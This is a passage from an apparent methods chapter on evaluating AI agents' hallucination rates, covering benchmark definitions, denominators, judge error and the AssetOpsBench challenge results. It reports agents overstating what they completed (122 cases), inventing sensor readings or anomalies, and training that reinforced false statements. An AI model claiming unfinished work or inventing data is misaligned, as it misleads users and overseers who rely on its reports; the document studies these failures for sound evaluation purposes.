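The AssetOpsBench comparison covers six metrics. If nothing had changed and the metrics were independent, the probability that at least one would have a p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%. The simplest remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.05/6, or about 0.008. The p-value for hallucination is 0.037, so the change is not significant after the correction. Each of the other five metrics changed by less than half a paired standard error.

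The correction is somewhat too strict here, because a run that fails on one metric often fails on others, so the six tests are not independent. An evaluator can avoid most of the problem by naming one main metric before the check and treating the rest as secondary. In this case, nobody appears to have chosen hallucination as the main metric in advance. It stands out because it changed the most, and the correction is meant for that situation.

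The same problem arises when evaluators test several versions of an agent. The better prompt in Ji's study beat the original by 5.83 points, with a p-value of 0.016. Correcting for the seven alternatives raised the p-value to 0.11. A second set of 120 examples then gave a gain of 5.00 points, which is more persuasive than any adjustment to the first result. *evalci* (2026), a software library for these calculations, reanalysed a public leaderboard and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not significant after correction.

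If the evaluator will claim equivalence ("no meaningful loss") only when all six metrics pass, they can test each metric at the ordinary 5% level, because a single failure blocks the claim. If they plan to report whichever metrics pass, each one needs a stricter test. *PRISM* used 98% intervals instead of 90% ones for its five separate claims.

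## Measuring an agent's hallucination rate

The calculations so far have treated every hallucination flag as correct, but the flags come from LLM judges, which make mistakes. Benchmarks differ in what the judge should look for. To interpret a rate such as 0.437, a reader also needs to know which runs the evaluator counted in the denominator.

### What counts as a hallucination

A chatbot hallucinates when its answer contains something that its sources don't support. An agent can do this too, but it can also make things up while it works. Suppose an agent has to report last week's cooling load for Chiller 6. It could:

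- state a load in its answer, although the database returned no readings
- call a tool that doesn't exist
- pass an invented sensor name to a real tool
- reason from a reading that no tool returned
- report that it saved a file it never wrote

Agents often claim to have finished work that they haven't. In the 881 agent records in *AssetOpsBench*, an automated search for new kinds of failure found 122 cases of agents overstating what they had completed.

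*MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines a hallucinated action as one that is unfaithful to the task instructions, the agent's action history or its current observations. For example, an agent hallucinates if it clicks a button that isn't on the page. The paper distinguishes hallucinations from other mistakes, such as opening the wrong page because the agent doesn't know the software.

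An unsupported statement can also be true. For example, an agent may guess the chiller's load correctly without looking it up. That guess still counts as a hallucination if the term covers any content that the available data do not support.

### What four benchmarks count

The AssetOpsBench challenge used one yes/no hallucination flag per run, so a run with one invented reading counted the same as a run with ten. It can also be unclear whether a rate based on such a flag counts the runs with hallucinations or the runs without them. In a sample of the feedback given to teams, Patel and colleagues list a "pass rate" of 18.2% for an agent that hallucinated on two of 11 questions. Their caption describes the pass rate as the share of questions without hallucinations, which would be 81.8%.

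*MIRAGE-Bench* measures hallucination per decision instead of per run. Zhang and colleagues ran agents on tasks from existing benchmarks and looked for moments that tend to produce hallucinations, such as when a page fails to change after a click. They saved everything the agent could see at each of these moments, then gave every model the same snapshot and asked for the next action. In one snapshot, the agent needs a list of participants from a colleague, who first asks which department organised the meeting, something the agent has no way of knowing. DeepSeek's chat model replied that it was the engineering department, while Gemini 2.5 Flash asked the user.

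Among the models that completed the whole test, all from 2024 or 2025, the hallucination rate ranged from 29.0% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 44.2% for Llama 3.1 70B. The test used snapshots of moments chosen for their risk, so these rates are a poor guide to how often an ordinary run contains a hallucination. The rates also depend on the mix of snapshots. For example, GPT-4o hallucinated in 59.3% of the snapshots where the user's goal was impossible, but in none of those where a pop-up appeared.

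In *AgentHallu*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to find the step that caused a hallucination. They classify a run as hallucinated if its final answer is wrong, and attribute the hallucination to the earliest step whose correction would have led to the right answer. In their example, an agent mislabels three regions in its first step and then passes the labels to a Python program, which produces a wrong result.

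Human annotators classified 443 of the 693 runs (64%) as hallucinated. This percentage doesn't estimate how often agents hallucinate, because Liu and colleagues removed runs without an answer, very short runs and runs on which four language models fully agreed. The best of 13 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found the step responsible for the hallucination in only 41.1% of cases, and for mistakes in using tools the five proprietary models averaged only 11.6%. The annotators initially agreed 98.9% of the time on whether a run was hallucinated, but only 77.9% on the responsible step. A count of hallucinated steps is therefore likely to be less reliable than a count of hallucinated runs.

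*LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, September 2026), a benchmark of 3,414 questions on Chinese law, uses the broadest definition of the four. An LLM judge reads the whole record of a run and checks it for 27 kinds of error. Nineteen are legal errors, such as citing an article that doesn't exist, and eight are errors in the agent's own work, such as misreading a search result. Giving the deadline for a civil appeal as 10 days instead of 15 counts as a hallucination, although many people would just call it a mistake.

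Each of the 18 systems made at least one of these errors in 89% or more of its runs. The questions were unusually hard, since Zhou and colleagues kept a question with a fixed answer only if six other models had failed it on all four attempts. When nearly every run contains an error, counting the runs with errors can hardly distinguish between systems. The benchmark therefore also measures *density*, the share of the applicable error types that appear in a run.

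The two measures can rank systems differently. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the model, the ReAct harness had errors in a smaller share of its runs than LawThinker (89.0% against 91.1%), but a higher density of legal errors (27.9% against 25.8%).

*LexAgentHallu* also looks for errors in runs that end in a correct answer. On questions with a fixed answer, an average of 68% of these runs contained a legal error, and 37% contained an error in the agent's own work. *AgentHallu* would classify all of these runs as free of hallucination.

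| Benchmark | Unit | Right answer after an invented step | Wrong answer with nothing invented | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssetOpsBench challenge | Run | Hallucination | No hallucination | No hallucination, unless the agent invented something earlier |
| *MIRAGE-Bench* | Decision | Depends on which decision the snapshot tests | No hallucination | Faithful if the agent correctly reports that it can't proceed |
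| *AgentHallu* | Run, then step | No hallucination | Hallucination | Left out |
| *LexAgentHallu* | Run, and type of error | Hallucination | Hallucination if it contains any of the 27 errors | Two of the harnesses force an answer when the agent runs out of steps |

Because of these differences, hallucination rates from different benchmarks can't be compared. Within one benchmark, if an evaluator changes the definition of hallucination between the development and held-out phases, the rate will change even if the agent stays the same.

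### Three denominators

Suppose an agent attempts 100 development questions and 100 held-out questions, once each. To keep the example simple, every run ends in a correct answer, a hallucinated answer or an abstention.

| | Development | Held-out |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60 | 35 |
| Hallucinated | 30 | 25 |
| Abstained | 10 | 40 |
| Hallucination rate, all runs | 30/100 = 30% | 25/100 = 25% |
| Hallucination rate, attempted runs | 30/90 = 33% | 25/60 = 42% |
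| Hallucination rate, runs without a correct answer | 30/40 = 75% | 25/65 = 38% |

The rate over all runs falls from 30% to 25%, so users who ask 100 questions will receive five fewer invented answers. The rate over attempted runs rises from 33% to 42%, so the answers they do get are less reliable. The rate over runs without a correct answer falls from 75% to 38%, because when the agent couldn't find the answer, it used to make one up most of the time, and now it usually declines.

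Depending on which of these figures an evaluator chose, they could accurately report that hallucination fell slightly, rose, or fell by half. None of the figures shows that the number of correct answers dropped from 60 to 35. Publishing the counts is therefore better, and readers can use them to calculate whichever rate they need.

In real runs, a correct answer may follow an invented step, and a wrong answer may contain nothing invented. If ten of the 60 correct development runs also contained a hallucination, the rate would rise to 40% of all runs and 44% of attempted runs. The rate over runs without a correct answer would stay at 75% because it excludes those ten runs. An evaluator who mistakenly counted them in the numerator would divide 40 by 40 and get 100%. To prevent this error, the published counts should show how many correct, wrong and unanswered runs the judge flagged, and how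 many it didn't.

The AssetOpsBench phase means are rates over all runs. Agents failed to complete the task in 56.7% of development runs, and the judge flagged 43.7% of all development runs. If every flagged run was uncompleted, the judge flagged 77% of the uncompleted development runs. The same calculation gives 62% for the held-out questions. Both percentages are upper limits, because the judge may also have flagged some completed runs and the means don't show how many.

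### Counting abstentions

Abstentions lower the hallucination rate over all runs, even if the agent hallucinates just as often when it answers. In the AssetOpsBench challenge, all 35 runs of the held-out question Q201 failed without being flagged for hallucination. Patel and colleagues interpret this as the system declining to act. If so, at most 350 of the 385 held-out runs were attempts, and the hallucination rate was at least 36.3% over those attempts, compared with 33.0% over all held-out runs.

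That interpretation may be wrong. All 35 runs also scored zero for clarity and for using tools in the right order, and it would be surprising if every agent had declined and none had done so clearly. A fault in recording or grading the runs could produce the same zeros. Someone would have to read the records to find out.

The corresponding development rate is unknown. "Lack of final answer" was the most common label in Patel and colleagues' analysis of failures (3,588 of 36,884 labels), so runs without an answer were probably not rare, but the published tables don't count them by phase. These runs may also contain hallucinations, because an agent may invent a reading before it stops.

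*MIRAGE-Bench* comes closer to separate accounting. Its judge recognises a third kind of action, called *incomplete*, in which the agent neither invents anything nor recognises the problem. For example, it may keep searching for a form field that doesn't exist. The benchmark reports a hallucination rate and a utility score from 0 to 1. If an incomplete action earns half as much as a faithful one, as the judge's scale of 0, 1 and 2 implies, the two published figures are enough to calculate all three shares:

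| Model | Faithful | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48.6% | 20.6% | 30.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 25.0% | 29.0% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet hallucinated less often than its predecessor, but it also acted faithfully less often. Both differences are small and may be due to chance. Still, a reader who saw only the last column might think the newer model is more reliable.

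Sometimes the correct response is to decline. One *AssetOpsBench* question asks for Chiller 9's predicted energy use in a particular week. The chiller had been switched off, so its power readings were all zero, and the expected answer is that the data are insufficient for a forecast. An evaluator should count an agent that says this as correct, not as abstaining. Crashes and timeouts need their own category, because running out of time is not a sign of caution.

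### Correcting for judge error

An LLM judge can miss a hallucination or flag a run that contains none. Its *sensitivity* is the share of truly hallucinated runs that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of clean runs that it leaves unflagged. The observed rate combines the hallucinations it catches with its false alarms:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

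Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the AssetOpsBench judge had a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9 in both phases. The corrected rates would be:

- development: (0.437 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.337 / 0.7 ≈ 0.48
- held-out: (0.330 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.230 / 0.7 ≈ 0.33

The held-out rate hardly changes, because at that rate the judge's missed hallucinations and false alarms almost cancel out. The fall between the phases grows from 0.107 to 0.153, but the evidence for a fall is no stronger, because dividing by 0.7 increases the standard error by the same factor. Uncertainty about the judge's sensitivity and specificity would increase the standard error further.

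The correction assumes that the judge is equally accurate on both sets. Suppose its specificity is 0.9 on both, but it catches 80% of hallucinations on the development questions and only 58% on the held-out ones. The true rate would then be 0.48 in both phases, and the judge's lower sensitivity on the held-out questions would explain the whole observed fall. This could happen if, for example, the held-out questions called for longer lists, in which a judge might more easily miss an invented item.

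The published rates for individual questions show that 0.8 and 0.9 can't be right for every question. The judge flagged 90.1% of the 242 runs of Q424, a development question about grouping work orders. A judge that catches 80% of hallucinations would be expected to flag only about 80% of the runs even if all of them were hallucinated, and the formula gives an impossible true rate of 114%. For Q201, where the judge flagged nothing, the formula gives −14%. The judge's accuracy therefore probably varies with the question, so its average accuracy can change when the questions change between phases.

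Errors also accumulate when a judge makes many checks per run. If a judge looks for the 27 errors in *LexAgentHallu* and each check has an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, it would flag 1 − 0.98²⁷, or 42%, of clean runs. In a sample of 1,395 decisions, the benchmark's judge agreed with legal experts 86.9% of the time. That is reasonable for a single check, but we can't infer the accuracy of the rate per run from it.

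### Checking the judge on each set

To measure sensitivity and specificity, the evaluator should have people label a random sample of runs from both sets. The sample should include runs that the judge didn't flag, since checking only the flagged runs would reveal false alarms but no missed hallucinations. The labellers should not see the judge's verdicts, which might influence them, or be told which set a run belongs to. At least two people should label each run, so that the evaluator can see how often they disagree.

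The sample has to be fairly large. If the true sensitivity is about 0.8, estimating it to within ten percentage points takes about 60 hallucinated runs from each set. If one in three runs is hallucinated, finding that many requires labelling about 180 runs per set.

*AssetOpsBench* checked its judge against human experts, but not on hallucination. Four experts labelled 40 tasks on six metrics. GPT-4.1 agreed with the experts 69% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.44. (Kappa adjusts for chance agreement, so 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.) Llama 4 Maverick agreed with them substantially more, so the researchers made it the main judge. They report kappas of 0.62 for task completion, 0.79 for data retrieval and 0.71 for result verification, but don't make clear whether these compare the experts with the judge or with one another.

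They give no figure for hallucination, and their published judge prompt doesn't cover it. The challenge's hallucination flag must therefore have come from a different or extended prompt, and Patel and colleagues report no human check of it.

*AssetOpsBench* ran its judge five times on each record, and the verdicts agreed about 97% of the time. This shows that the judge is consistent, but human labels are still needed to check its accuracy because it could miss the same kind of hallucination every time.

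A judge's overall agreement with people can also mislead. If 10% of runs contain a hallucination, a judge that never flags anything will agree with people 90% of the time. *MIRAGE-Bench* partly avoids this problem by reporting that its judge, o4-mini, matched human labels on 75.6% of 160 samples overall and on 78.9% of the hallucinated ones. The second figure is close to a sensitivity, but correcting the hallucination rate would also require the judge's specificity.

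A judge's accuracy depends partly on the evidence it receives. The published *AssetOpsBench* prompt supplies the question, a description of the expected answer, the agent's thinking and its final response, but has no separate place for raw tool output. Unless the agent's recorded thinking includes that output, a judge can't distinguish a real sensor reading from a plausible invented one. Human labellers should check the claims against the underlying data, even if the judge can't, because otherwise both may accept the same invented claim.

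### What to record

An evaluator who publishes a hallucination rate should record the following for each set:

- **Definition:** what counts as a hallucination, whether this includes invented steps as well as statements in the answer, and whether a "yes" means that the run contained one.
- **Denominator:** which runs the rate covers, with the number of flagged and unflagged runs among the correct, wrong and unanswered ones. Justified refusals belong with the correct answers, and crashes and timeouts should have their own count.
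- **Judge and version:** the exact model, prompt and temperature, and the number of verdicts per run. If any of these changed between phases, one version of the judge should grade both sets again.
- **Evidence shown to the judge:** whether it saw only the answer or also the agent's actions, the tools' output and the expected answer.
- **Human agreement:** how many runs people labelled, how often they agreed with one another, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity, with their margins of error.

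## Interpreting a change in hallucination rate

If a frozen agent's hallucination rate is lower on the held-out questions than on the development questions, then the questions differed, the agent declined more of them, the judge graded them differently, or the change was luck, because the agent itself hasn't become more truthful. When the evaluator compares whole phases, as in the AssetOpsBench challenge, different systems may also have produced the two rates.

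Each of these causes can also raise the rate, and so can three others: the agent memorised answers that no longer apply, its developers wrote rules against errors that the new questions don't trigger, or the new questions require data that don't exist.

### Causes, patterns and tests

The other results usually narrow the list of causes, and a specific test can then separate those that remain.

| Held-out rate | Possible cause | Pattern in the other results | Test |
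|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | Better systems ran on the held-out questions | Completion rises on most questions | Run the same frozen systems on both sets |
| Lower | The held-out questions were easier | Completion rises, often on a few pairs | Run an untuned reference system on both sets |
| Lower | The agent abstained more | Unanswered runs increase, while completion stays level or falls | Count correct, hallucinated and unanswered runs, then compare at the same answer rate |
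| Lower | The judge behaved differently | The judge flags fewer runs, but human readers find as many hallucinations as before | Have people label runs from both sets |
| Lower | Chance | A few pairs supply most of the change | Calculate a paired interval, then add question pairs |
| Higher | Memorised answers or facts no longer apply | Completion falls, and wrong answers match development answers | Change a fact in a copy of the database and see whether the answer changes |
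| Higher | Rules against known errors don't carry over | The errors named in the rules stay rare, and other kinds appear | Remove the rules and rerun both sets |
| Higher | The questions lack supporting data | Retrieval falls, and flags cluster on those questions | Look for the data by hand |

Better systems and easier questions produce almost the same pattern, so it usually takes new runs to tell them apart. Memorisation is easier to recognise. For example, if an agent's prompt lists the sensors on Chiller 6, the agent can skip a lookup on questions about Chiller 6, but when asked about a machine with different sensors, it may report some that the machine doesn't have.

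Abstention can lower the hallucination rate considerably without producing more correct answers. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trained search agents on sets of example runs with different shares of refusals. With no refusals in the training examples, the agent answered every question and got 53.0% right. With 10% refusals, it declined 10.9% of the questions and got 52.5% of all questions right, so wrong answers fell from 47.0% to 36.6% of all questions. That drop is about as large as the fall in hallucination in the AssetOpsBench challenge.

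*KGHaluBench* (2026), a benchmark of factual knowledge, shows the same effect between two models. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave a correct description in 38.8% of cases, but Llama hallucinated in 30.0% and Gemma in 58.7%. By subtraction, Llama abstained in about 31% of cases and Gemma in about 3%. Llama hallucinated on 44% of the questions it attempted, and Gemma on 60%. This remaining difference would be expected if Llama mostly abstained on questions it would have answered incorrectly.

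For this reason, *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) argues that comparisons of how well models abstain must hold the answer rate fixed. One way is to give every answer a confidence score and withhold the least confident ones until both systems answer the same share of questions. This works well for comparing two systems on the same questions, but comparing results on a development set and a held-out set needs more care, because one set may contain more questions that an agent should decline.

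A high completion rate is not evidence that an agent abstains when it should. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested 17 models on tasks in eight categories, where the right decision was sometimes to act and sometimes to abstain. Models that acted more accurately tended to abstain slightly less accurately (correlation −0.25).

A judge's errors can also depend on the questions. In *Beyond Final Answers*, Badave, Borse and colleagues (2026) had people and an LLM judge label 225 agent runs on AssetOpsBench tasks. The judge caught 92% of the runs people considered hallucinated, but also flagged 36 of the 71 runs people considered clean. It sometimes reported a hallucination when the agent had only said that a tool had failed. A judge like this would give fewer false flags on questions where tools fail less often, even if the agents hallucinated just as much.

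### The fall from 0.437 to 0.330

One pair of questions, Q203 and Q201, makes the AssetOpsBench results look like a case of abstention or a change in the judge. With the pair included, the hallucination rate fell by almost 11 points, while none of the other five metrics moved by more than four. The table shows the change in each metric with and without the pair.

| Metric | Change, all 11 pairs | Change, without Q203 and Q201 |
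|---|---|---|
| Task completion | +0.038 | +0.121 |
| Data retrieval | +0.038 | +0.131 |
| Result verification | +0.017 | +0.100 |
| Sequence | −0.010 | +0.066 |
| Clarity | +0.015 | +0.100 |
| Hallucination | −0.108 | −0.105 |

On the other ten pairs, all six metrics improved together. We would expect this from either better systems or easier questions, and there is evidence for both.

The entries selected for the held-out phase had led the whole pool by 11 points on the development questions. That lead is close to the 12-point rise in completion on the ten pairs, but some of it came from selecting entries that had been lucky on the development questions, and that part would not have carried over to the held-out ones.

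The change from Q8 to Q11 accounts for about a third of the fall in hallucination, and selection is unlikely to explain it. Completion rose from 22.5% to 74.3% on this pair, far more than the selected entries' average lead. Q8 asks for Chiller 6's tonnage readings (its cooling output) in the last week of 2020, and Q11 asks for all of its sensor data in the last week of April. *AssetOpsBench* reports that the sensor records contain missing values and gaps, which its developers deliberately kept. If the tonnage readings are missing for that December week, agents answering Q8 may invent them. Anyone with the database could check in a few minutes whether the readings are missing.

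The remaining causes are harder to exclude. One judge graded all six metrics, so if it was more lenient on the held-out questions, every metric could have improved at once. Nobody has published human labels that would reveal this. The fall could also be due to chance, since its paired interval only just excludes zero.

The most useful missing figure is the selected entries' hallucination rate on the development questions. The platform gave every submission a hallucination mark for each question, so the organisers should be able to calculate this rate without rerunning anything. If it was already close to 0.33, selection would explain most of the fall.

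### Thirty-five runs with six zeros

All 35 runs of Q201, the question about types of time-series analysis, scored zero on all six metrics, including hallucination. Patel and colleagues interpret this as the system declining to act. But a sample of team feedback in the same paper includes a question with the same six zeros, which they describe as "complete task breakdown", so six zeros could mean either.

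Q201 looks easy to answer. *AssetOpsBench* describes a tool called aitasks that lists the available AI tasks with a description of each, so a single call should have been enough. The other three forecasting questions are about supported models, which a different tool lists, and agents completed those questions in 74% to 81% of runs.

The zeros for clarity are evidence against refusals. On the three other held-out questions that no agent completed, the judge still passed between 31% and 43% of runs for clarity. If Q201 had a 31% pass rate, the probability that 35 independent runs would all fail would be about two in a million.

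Alternatively, the agents may have worked on the question but no answer reached the judge. The runs of Q201 sent an average of about 20,000 tokens to the model, so the agents started work. Every entry used the same underlying tools, so a broken aitasks could have stopped every entry on Q201 without affecting the other forecasting questions. However, an agent that called the right tool should sometimes have passed for sequence even if the tool returned nothing.

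The simplest explanation for all the zeros is a single grading fault, though this is a guess. The scoring program may record "no" for all six metrics when it can't read the judge's verdict. On five metrics, "no" means the run failed, but on hallucination it means the run was clean, so the fault would make the hallucination rate look better than it was.

The explanation matters because it determines what to do with the 35 runs:

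- If they were refusals, they belong in the count as abstentions.
- If they were technical failures, the evaluator should report them separately. Without this pair, the rate fell from 0.467 to 0.363.
- If the grading failed, the true held-out rate could be anywhere from 0.330, if none of the 35 runs contained a hallucination, to 0.421, if all of them did. In the second case, nearly the whole fall would disappear.

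Reading a few of the agents' final answers and the judge's original replies would probably settle the question. Giving the judge a correct answer to Q201 would also help. If it still returned six zeros, the grading would be at fault.

### Whether hallucination predicts failure

Patel and colleagues report a correlation of about −0.93 between a question's hallucination rate and its composite score. They call hallucination a "strong leading indicator" of wider failure.

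Part of this correlation is built into the calculation, because the composite is the average of the five positive metrics minus the hallucination rate. Let *m* be that average and *h* the hallucination rate, with standard deviations s_m and s_h across questions. Even if *m* and *h* were unrelated, the correlation between the composite and *h* would be:

r = −s_h / √(s_m² + s_h²)

Across the 22 questions, s_m is about 0.30 and s_h about 0.29, which gives −0.70. The published tables allow a fairer comparison with scores that don't already include hallucination.

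| Hallucination rate compared with | All 22 questions | Without Q201 |
|---|---|---|
| Composite score | −0.93 | −1.00 |
| Average of the five positive metrics | −0.75 | −0.98 |
| Task completion | −0.82 | −0.99 |

The link is therefore real, and apart from Q201 it is almost perfect. But averages over many runs tend to correlate more strongly than individual runs, because averaging removes most of the variation between runs of the same question. Badave and colleagues measured the link run by run and found a correlation of −0.79 between hallucination and task completion. Hallucinations occurred in 2.3% of completed runs (1 of 43) and 90.0% of the others (153 of 170).

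These totals match the human labels for hallucination, while the completion marks came from AssetOpsBench's own evaluation, so one judge marking bad runs down on both measures cannot fully explain the link. Part of the link follows from the definitions, because the study counts an agent as hallucinating if it skips a required step or claims success without finishing, and an agent that does either has usually failed the task as well. The instructions limit this overlap by requiring reviewers to find clear evidence of invention before calling a failure a hallucination.

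"Leading" is the weakest part of the claim. A leading indicator has to appear before the thing it predicts, but an evaluator marks both hallucination and task completion after the run has ended. Sometimes the failure comes first. In an example from Badave and colleagues, a user asks whether a chiller's water flow showed any anomalies in a certain week. The anomaly-detection tool returns nothing, and the agent then reports that it found anomalies. A warning based on hallucination would have come too late, because the tool had already failed. Badave and colleagues interpret the association in the opposite direction from the retrospective, treating failure to complete a task as a sign of hallucination.

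If an evaluator already knows which runs were completed, the hallucination flag adds little information. In the same data, guessing that every uncompleted run was hallucinated and every completed one was clean would be right for 195 of 213 runs, or 92%. The flag does separate the 170 failures into 153 that contained a hallucination and 17 that didn't. This distinction can matter a great deal to users, because an agent that reports a failed tool delays them, while one that invents an anomaly may send a technician to a healthy chiller.

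It is therefore useful to report the share of failed runs that contain a hallucination alongside the completion rate. For the ten AssetOpsBench pairs that exclude Q203 and Q201, and assuming that the judge flagged only uncompleted runs, the calculation is:

- development: 0.467 / (1 − 0.396) = 77%
- held-out: 0.363 / (1 − 0.517) = 75%

The share of failures that involved hallucination hardly changed. If it had stayed at exactly 77%, the 12-point rise in completion would by itself have lowered the hallucination rate by 9.4 points, about 90% of the fall on these pairs. The agents hallucinated less on the held-out questions mainly because they failed less often. The fall in hallucination therefore largely repeats the evidence from task completion, including the effects of selection and easier questions, and is not separate evidence against overfitting.

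### An entry with instructions against hallucination

The prompt for one planning entry included explicit instructions against hallucinating and exact guidance on using the tools. The entry scored 71.43 on the public questions and 45.45 on the hidden ones, the largest drop among the planning entries whose strategies Patel and colleagues describe.

They suggest that the instructions suppressed errors common on the public questions, such as invented equipment names, but caused new failures on the hidden questions, where the typical errors were different. They acknowledge that such explanations rest on association, because they did not rerun entries with parts removed.

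The drop is uncertain. The public score of 71.43 is five out of seven, which a single attempt at 11 questions can't produce. Some of the public questions may have gone unscored, but the paper doesn't explain the figure. Going from five of seven questions to five of 11 is weak evidence of a decline (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.37). If the public score had been eight of 11, the p-value would be 0.39. The organisers had also chosen the entry for its high public score, so some decline was likely anyway.

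Other planning entries also declined, by an average of 11.3 points. Every entry failed Q201, regardless of its prompt. The entry that Patel and colleagues consider equivalent to the starter code completed six hidden questions, only one more than the entry with the instructions.

The proposed mechanism also fits the questions poorly. Most of the hidden questions are about machines that appear in the public set, so a rule against inventing equipment names should still have helped. If the explanation is right, the entry should have produced few hallucinations on the public questions and new kinds on the hidden ones. The entry's published scores cover only task completion, so they can't confirm this prediction.

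Instructions of this kind may instead make an agent too cautious. In *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), instructions alone reduced the hallucination rate to zero for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, but both models then declined 10% of the questions they could have answered. This may have happened here too, but extra caution would normally lower the public score as well, so it would explain the drop only if the agent was more cautious on the hidden questions. Testing this would require running the entry with and without the instructions on both sets, several times per question, and counting the abstentions.

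### When training changes the model itself

Every AssetOpsBench entry used the same fixed model, so tuning could not change what the model had memorised. When developers also train the model's weights, its hallucination rate can be higher or lower on training questions than on held-out ones.

In *EpiK-Eval*, Prato, Huang and colleagues (2023) report an early example of a higher hallucination rate on test questions than on training material. They trained small language models on 1,800 short invented stories, giving some models each story whole and others each sentence as a separate document. The models had to recite the relevant story before answering each question, and the researchers measured the share of recited sentences that contained an error. This share never exceeded 0.2% on the training material. On the test questions, it was slightly higher for models trained on whole stories and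 much higher for those trained on separate sentences.

The test questions were about stories from the training data, so the models had already seen every fact they needed. They had trouble retrieving those facts in response to a new question and, for the split stories, combining them. A near-zero hallucination rate on training material is therefore a poor guide to how reliably a model can use the same facts elsewhere. The rate on test questions fell as the models got larger, but all the models in the study were much smaller than current ones.

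In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) show how training can instead make hallucinations more likely on the training questions. They trained six open models with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers to factual questions. A model could reach a correct answer after making false statements in its reasoning. For example, it might suggest that Mount Everest is in Arizona, correct itself and still earn the reward. The reward reinforced everything the model had written, including the false statement.

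The researchers collected false statements from rewarded answers and turned each into a multiple-choice question with the false statement as one of the options. After training, the models chose these statements 4.83 percentage points more often than before. For false statements from questions the models had not trained on, the increase was only 0.17 points. The effect was strongest on the hardest training questions, and it was almost as strong when the model had retracted the statement during its reasoning. When the correct answer was "none of the above", the models picked it 7.23 points less often after training.

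Atmakuru and Goyal caution that a model that chooses a false statement from a list wouldn't necessarily produce it unprompted. But they also found that the models assigned the statements a higher probability after training. If the effect carries over to ordinary answers, a trained agent could hallucinate less on held-out questions than on development questions because training taught it falsehoods about the development questions. A lower held-out rate would then be a sign of overfitting. An evaluator can check for this by also testing the model as it was before training, using both sets of questions. If training taught it falsehoods about the development questions, its hallucination rate will have risen on them, or fallen less than on the held-out questions.

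## Tracing a performance gap to its cause

Comparing scores can show that a gain shrank on new questions, but not what produced the gain or why it shrank. For example, Patel and colleagues could only suggest why individual AssetOpsBench entries scored lower, because they did not rerun entries with parts removed.

To narrow down the cause of a performance gap, an evaluator can look through the system and its records for a part that might be responsible, then rerun the system without it. The evaluator can also give the original system the same computing budget as the optimised one, and repeat the whole optimisation with a new random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices).

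### Reading the records and the code

Failed runs can be sorted by how they ended without running the agent again. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* sorts them into errors, timeouts and wrong answers. GPT-5.6 Sol revised its own harness on tasks from five benchmarks. Its average score on five other benchmarks then rose by 12.5 points, but most of the rise came from BrowseComp-Plus, which requires searching a large collection of documents. The original harness passed the full output of every command to the model, and 65 tasks ended in an error because the output exceeded the model's input limit. The revised harness shortened long outputs, and the agent answered 57 of those 65 tasks correctly. On the other four benchmarks, the average gain was 1.6 points, with an interval that included zero. So the improvement carries over to new tasks, but mainly to those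 where long outputs would otherwise stop the agent.

Code can also explain why a gain failed to carry over. In *Elicitation or Expansion?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) had software optimise a harness on three prediction tasks, including naming the criminal charges in a legal case, and then tested it on new datasets. On Banking77, a set of bank customers' queries, the optimised harness found the right label within four attempts for 79% of them, compared with 90% for the original.

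The harness chose its prompt based on the number and average length of the possible labels. This rule gave Banking77 a prompt that allowed several labels per answer, a format that suits legal cases with several charges. Each Banking77 query has exactly one correct label, so an answer with two labels counted as wrong.

### Stored answers in a research agent

A prompt may contain something that looks like the cause of a performance gap but isn't. Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, tuned an agent that searches a fixed collection of news articles and writes reports with citations. They used GEPA, an optimiser in which a language model reads records of runs and written feedback, then rewrites the prompts. The agent had two prompts, one for an orchestrator that plans and writes the report and one for a researcher that searches the articles.

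A report scored zero if its answer was wrong. Otherwise, its score from 0 to 1 depended on whether the cited pages existed, were relevant, supported the claims and had correct numbering. LLM judges assessed relevance and support.

GEPA read records from 24 training questions and used 24 validation questions to choose among the original prompts and six revised versions. The researchers kept 500 questions for the final test. No topic appeared in more than one of the three sets.

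| Questions | Original prompts | Tuned prompts | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 validation | 0.672 | 0.874 | 0.202 |
| 500 held-out | 0.702 | 0.781 | 0.079 |
| 24 training | 0.695 | 0.784 | 0.090 |

(The gain on the training questions comes from unrounded scores.) The held-out gain has a 95% interval from 0.051 to 0.107, so the tuning clearly helped. But the validation gain was more than twice as large. An obvious possible cause is that GEPA had copied training questions into the tuned prompts, with their answers and the addresses of the sources. These lists made up 52% of the orchestrator's prompt and 39% of the researcher's.

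If the stored answers raised scores, the gain should be largest on the questions they answer. But the gain on the exact training questions was only 0.090, close to the held-out gain. Lumer and colleagues conclude that the stored answers did not raise scores. They attribute the 0.123 difference between the validation and held-out gains to luck in prompt selection, because GEPA picked the best of several prompts using only 24 questions and a noisy judge.

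### Testing that conclusion

The conclusion about selection luck is probably right, and the strongest support for it is how the researchers split the questions. The lists stored answers to the training questions, and the validation questions were about other topics, so the lists could hardly have raised the validation score.

The result on the training questions is weaker evidence. Judging from the held-out results, the change in score had a standard deviation of about 0.32 across questions. With 24 questions and one run each, the standard error is about 0.065 and the 95% interval for the gain is about −0.05 to 0.23, which includes both 0.079 and 0.202. The system also answered about 22 of the 24 training questions correctly with the original prompts, so the stored answers could have corrected at most about two.

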